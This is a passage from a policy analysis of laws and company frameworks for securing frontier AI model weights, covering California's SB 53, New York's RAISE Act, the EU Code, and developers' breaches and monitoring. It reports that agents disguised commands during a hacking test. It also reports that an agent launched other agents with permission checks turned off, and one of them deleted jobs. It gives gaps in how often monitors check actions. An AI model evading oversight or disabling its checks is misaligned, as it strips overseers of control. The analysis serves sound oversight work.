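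SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum for this protection, so a developer could meet the requirement with a plan that stops only amateurs, although customers, journalists and competitors could read the plan.

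SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claims to protect its weights against organised crime can therefore break the law by failing to do so. This gives honest companies a reason to write precisely, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. Providers have less reason to limit their promises under the EU's duty, because their protection must be adequate whatever they have promised.

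The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is a small sum for a developer with billions in revenue, unless it commits many violations. The developer may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

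Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a foreign intelligence service could steal a leading model and use it quietly for years without meeting this part of the definition.

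New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law. Like California's law, the act requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made some thefts reportable before anyone was hurt, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version follows California's narrower definition of a reportable incident. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

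### Federal attempts to override the states

The US has no federal law that matches Article 55, but federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state rules.

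An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act unless Congress or a court overrides them. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's.

The federal government briefly adopted a rule about weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export-control list, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Sending them abroad would generally have required a licence. The rule made exceptions for 18 allies, including only ten of the EU's 27 member states. It didn't cover published weights. Much like Commitment 6 of the Code, it also didn't cover closed models less powerful than the best open one.

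Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. If a future administration revived it, the example developer might need a licence to copy its two terabytes of weights to a data centre in Warsaw, even if they were perfectly encrypted. The rule was meant to control where a developer may send its weights, whereas Article 55 requires the developer to protect them wherever they are.

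### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

The case tests which safeguards are good enough, which SB 53 mostly leaves developers to decide. The break-in also fits the law's list of reportable incidents poorly. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in killed or injured nobody and did far less damage. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents disguised some commands during a hacking test, but only on a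 small scale.

Although California's suit isn't about stolen weights, a judgment on what a careful developer should have done could influence how courts assess a later theft, because the same sandboxes, log-ins and alerts protect weights. A developer facing both a lawsuit and an EU investigation also has to give consistent answers in each. If it tells the AI Office that an attack was foreseeable and tells a Californian court that nobody could have predicted it, the AI Office or the court may eventually read what it told the other.

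### One security programme for all three laws

A developer that builds its security to the EU standard will usually have more than enough to describe in its American frameworks, so it doesn't need three sets of protections. The paperwork and deadlines are harder to combine.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Can one programme cover all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
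| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California | Check each law separately |
| Protecting weights | Adequate protection; signatories also set a Security Goal and follow Appendix 4 | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights, and do it | Much the same as California | Yes, if it meets the EU duty |
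| Public document | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | A framework, with any redactions explained | A framework | Largely, if it covers every subject on the American lists |
| Confidential security file | A Model Report without redactions | No equivalent | No equivalent | No; the EU needs its own file |
| Theft with no known injury | Signatories report within five days | Not reportable as a theft | Not reportable as a theft | Report to the EU |
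| Theft that leads to a death | Signatories report the death within ten days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | Prepare for the shortest deadline |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Each authority can act separately |

In the example, the developer discovers the theft on 8 June 2028 and reports it to the AI Office by 13 June. It does not have to report to California or New York yet. If it learns on 1 August that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital and that a patient died as a result, New York's deadline is 4 August, the Code's is 11 August and California's is 16 August. If the attack is continuing and more patients are in danger, the developer instead has 24 hours to alert the authorities in California.

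## Judging whether developers' protections are adequate

Developers give the AI Office the fullest account of their security in a confidential Model Report. Everyone else has to judge from what developers publish, what outsiders can find out and what has already gone wrong.

### What six developers promise

Most leading developers publish a framework describing which dangerous model abilities would make them tighten security. They revise these frameworks often, so each row below applies only to the dated version. The last column shows which developers signed the Code's safety and security chapter.

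| Developer and document | Attackers it claims to stop | Measures it names | What triggers stronger security | Published outside check | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026), Risk Report (August 2026) | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies; not sophisticated insiders or states with novel exploits | Ten, including outflow limits and two-person approval | Mostly no fixed trigger; it promises at least its current protections | Press report of reviews, which it disputes | Yes |
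| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No fixed list | Layered defences, restricted access, encryption, outside audits | "High" ability; "Critical" ability also requires safeguards during development | The same press report | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Depends on the RAND level | Few of its own; it refers to RAND's levels | SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it | None known | Yes |
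| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Not specified | Access for a small team; unspecified protection against hacking | "High" or "critical" risk | None known | No |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | Little detail on weights | None stated for weights | None known | Yes, this chapter only |
| Mistral | No framework among the 12 that METR compared in December 2025 | – | – | None known | Yes |

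No outside team has published the results of trying to steal weights from any of these companies. The public has only the companies' word that the measures in the table exist and work.

Google DeepMind's security levels look low compared with the Code. Its framework sets SL2 for a model that helps with biological weapons, but stopping the outside attackers described in the Code's glossary takes SL3. Google may well have better security than its framework sets out, since many people in the field regard it as a leader, but the framework doesn't show this.

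OpenAI's triggers leave a different gap, because slowing a release keeps a model from customers but doesn't stop a thief from taking the existing weights. In August 2026, for example, the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic has published more about weight security than the other five, so its changes of plan are the easiest to follow. In October 2024 it listed the controls it planned for its ASL-3 standard, calling the plans non-binding. The list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and only after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake weights as bait for intruders and search its offices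 for listening devices.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its security standard for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the threats the standard had to protect against. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, with or without state involvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the reasoning in its changelog. The biological threat Anthropic had in mind required many people to have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic considered a jailbreak that anyone could use a more likely cause of this than theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights.

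That reasoning is flawed because a single insider who posts the weights online gives a model without safeguards to anyone who wants one. It has also become less convincing over time. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic observed that theft becomes more attractive as the company closes the other routes to such a model.

The exclusion also fits poorly with the Code, which requires a signatory's Security Goal to cover insiders and counts senior researchers among them in its glossary. This doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic's policy is voluntary and the company deals with stricter legal requirements in separate documents. The AI Office can ask for those documents, but the public can't read them to check whether they set a different goal from the policy's.

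Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but its own plan is protection at least as strong as ASL-3. It promises to delay development to strengthen protections only in a few situations, for example if it is clearly ahead of its rivals with a model that can automate AI research.

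GovAI, a research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, but the first has a drawback, because readers no longer have a commitment that tells them when Anthropic will reach SL4.

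Anthropic then changed the threshold itself in May 2026, from AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give significant help to relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The SL4 recommendation might already have applied under the old wording. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about, which may be true, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it made the change for that reason or because a model was about to cross the old threshold.

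### What the August 2026 report disclosed

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, lists the ten controls that Anthropic named:

- limits on outgoing data, and approval by two people for access to weights;
- approved software only, approved devices only, and hardware security keys;
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be, and hourly log-in checks for privileged cloud accounts;
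- a divided network, central monitoring for unusual behaviour, and a block on privileged operations from unapproved locations.

Anthropic's list of ten controls is sensible, and several items match Appendix 4 of the Code. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six. A caveat on an egress limit, for example, could be that the limit excludes one data centre or that engineers can switch it off. It is reasonable to hide such details from thieves, but without them readers can't judge from the published list whether the controls would stop anyone.

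The report revealed more about monitoring. Anthropic's systems check a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If an agent made 100 suspicious requests in the second category and the system sampled requests independently, the chance that it would check at least one is about 18 percent (1 − 0.998^100).

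In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing, a sign that a quieter insider, human or AI, would not have left. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It now has controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses sensitive clusters. Nothing suggests that these agents touched any weights.

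Outsiders have checked parts of this system. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on models that act against their developer's wishes. The report includes weight security among the barriers to such models. But the reviewers worked only from the report, without testing the protections it describes, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

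Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from assessing the overall risk, both at once. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to demand a review since April 2026. The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not done so.

### The delay of November 2026

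On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to other projects, including alignment.

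A company that isn't ready to protect the model is right to postpone the run. Anthropic did so even though it put the company at some disadvantage, and this is the strongest evidence that it takes weight security seriously. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

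The passage refers to a "higher standard" of security but doesn't name an attacker, a level or a test that the protections must pass before training starts. The standard wasn't in the company's policy either. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one (Anthropic, 2026). So if training begins in January, outsiders will know that at least six weeks have passed, but not how much safer Anthropic has made the weights in that time.

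Better evidence may come from embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with some and wants legislation to require them. They could examine the redacted material, provided that their job includes weight security and they can publish what they find.

### Ratings, estimates and breaches

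Published safety ratings are of little use for judging weight security. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies. None scored above a C+. SaferAI scored companies' published risk management in 2025, and Anthropic scored highest, with 35 percent. Both methods rely heavily on documents, so a company can improve its score by writing a better framework. Neither organisation tested security by trying to break in, and a company with strong security but poor documentation would score badly.

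Expert estimates of security levels address adequacy more directly, but they rest on less evidence. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that most leading developers were at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies. She co-leads a group of about 40 people that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028, so she has a reason to stress the shortfall.

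The reviews that the *Financial Times* described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The two estimates suggest that the leading developers' security improved by less than one level in 18 months, while their models became far more capable. The estimates come from different people using different information, so the trend is uncertain. Anthropic's objection that the reviewers hadn't seen its internal systems is fair, but Anthropic could address it by giving them access.

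Confirmed breaches show which parts of a company fail first:

- In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff that April, but the public learned of it from the *New York Times* in July 2024.
- In 2025 an xAI employee left a key to the company's API in public code. It gave access to dozens of private models and still worked about two months after a security firm had warned the employee.
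- In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

None of the three cases is known to have exposed weights. The weak points were a chat system, a careless employee and a supplier, all outside the secure weight storage that the frameworks describe. In two of the cases the access lasted for weeks. A thief with that much time would have finished before the 90-minute response period began, so the short response time is less reassuring than it sounds.

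### Does each company set its own bar?

Critics of the Code can point out that "adequate" has no minimum level, so a company can choose a goal it already meets. CSET partly answers this by noting that providers must set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, so they can't change them midway through a release decision.

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers just before the standard first applied, and it reworded the weapons threshold as its models improved. It made each change publicly and gave a reason, but each made the standard easier to meet.

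A stronger reply is that the AI Office can reject a goal it finds too modest. But it has not yet published a decision on what is adequate, so companies have to guess and critics remain unsatisfied. Defenders of the Code also argue that a fixed level of protection would soon be outdated and that companies would do no more than meet it. These are good arguments against a fixed list of controls, but they are weaker against a minimum that defines which attackers the protections must stop and lets companies choose their methods.

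In METR's sample framework, for example, the developer must meet RAND's SL3 goal before it develops a model that can succeed half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the Code prescribes no such tiers and that the sample's protections may not be enough. Even so, an outsider could check whether a company had kept this commitment, which most of the frameworks in the table don't allow. Dropping the similar minimum from the draft Code looks like a mistake. Models no better than a downloadable one would have been exempt, so the minimum needn't have burdened companies with old or weak models.

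### Can a private company keep out a state?

Developers' protections probably can't stop a state that makes stealing the weights a top priority. Anthropic says that no leading developer can stop states that use novel chains of exploits, and Thiergart thinks SL5 will need governments and industry to work together. Some people conclude that spending heavily on defences against states is pointless.

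This treats security as all or nothing. Suppose, with hypothetical percentages, that a state has a 60 percent chance each year of stealing a company's newest model, and stronger defences would cut that to 20 percent. If each year's outcome is independent, the chance of at least one theft in three years falls from 94 to 49 percent, and the chance that the state gets the new model every year falls from 22 percent to under 1 percent. Since stolen weights lose much of their value within months, a thief who succeeds once and then fails soon falls behind. Similar reductions would show the same pattern.

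A state might attempt sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart argues that once AI does much of the work of developing AI, rival states will have strong reasons to sabotage each other's systems, even if their models are equally good. A state that already has a comparable model gains little by copying the weights, but it could gain a lot by secretly damaging a training run. Defences against theft and sabotage overlap a great deal.

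Under the Code, a developer that can't reduce a risk to an acceptable level isn't supposed to go ahead. If a company objects that nobody could stop a particular attacker, that is therefore a reason to ask why it is building something the attacker would want. Anthropic answers that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument may justify continuing to train, but not putting off measures that a company could take this year. Article 55 also doesn't obviously take the argument into account, since the duty concerns the provider's own model.

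### Does strong security cost too much?

At the top security level, SL5, Thiergart expects that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI developers. She also doubts that leading engineers would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert, and leaves open whether a company could serve customers from an SL5 system at all.

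The burden on developers is easier to bear at lower levels. Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice, since it equalled about a third of the four-month lead that closed models had over open ones in early 2026. But investors didn't seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. A single day's trading proves little, but it does count against the claim that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

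Critics on the other side want a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably with international coordination. This criticism concerns the six-week delay as a way to slow AI down. The delay could still help a great deal, or not at all, in finishing a security project before the training run that needs it, depending on what was left to do.

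The complaint that security favours large firms has more substance. If a programme to stop crime groups costs €40 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns €20 billion and 10 percent for one that earns €400 million. A smaller firm can reduce its costs by training in one place, keeping few copies and renting from a cloud company that has already paid for guards and protected hardware. It can't avoid the expense entirely, nor should it, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when stolen from a small company. Public money for shared secure facilities would be a better remedy than a lower standard. Thiergart suggests other incentives, such as cheaper electricity for companies that reach a given security level.

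### Questions for an assessor

Assessors may be officials, outside auditors, customers or members of the company's own board. Few of them will get to test the systems themselves, so their judgment depends heavily on asking questions that require specific answers.

| Question | Answers that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which attackers must the protections stop, and which do you exclude? | "Sophisticated attackers", with no budget or skills attached; an exclusion for the people with the most access |
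| When did you last change a goal or threshold, and what would the old one require today? | The change came shortly before a model reached the old threshold, and nobody has compared the two |
| Who outside the company has tried to take the weights? | Reviewers have only read documents, or the company chose what they could publish |
| How many people can read decrypted weights, including staff at cloud companies? | Nobody has counted, or the count covers only employees |
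| Which people, agents and machines does your monitoring miss? | "None", without a test to show it; a sensitive cluster on the list with no date for fixing it |
| How long would a compressed copy take to leave, and how soon would someone stop it? | The company knows only one of the two figures, or the second is larger |
| How did you discover your last three incidents? | Something broke, or an outsider called |
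| What would make you postpone a training run? | Nothing specific, or only a decision by competitors to do the same |
| If a capable state could steal this model, why is that risk acceptable? | "No one can stop a state", with no account of what a thief could do with the weights |
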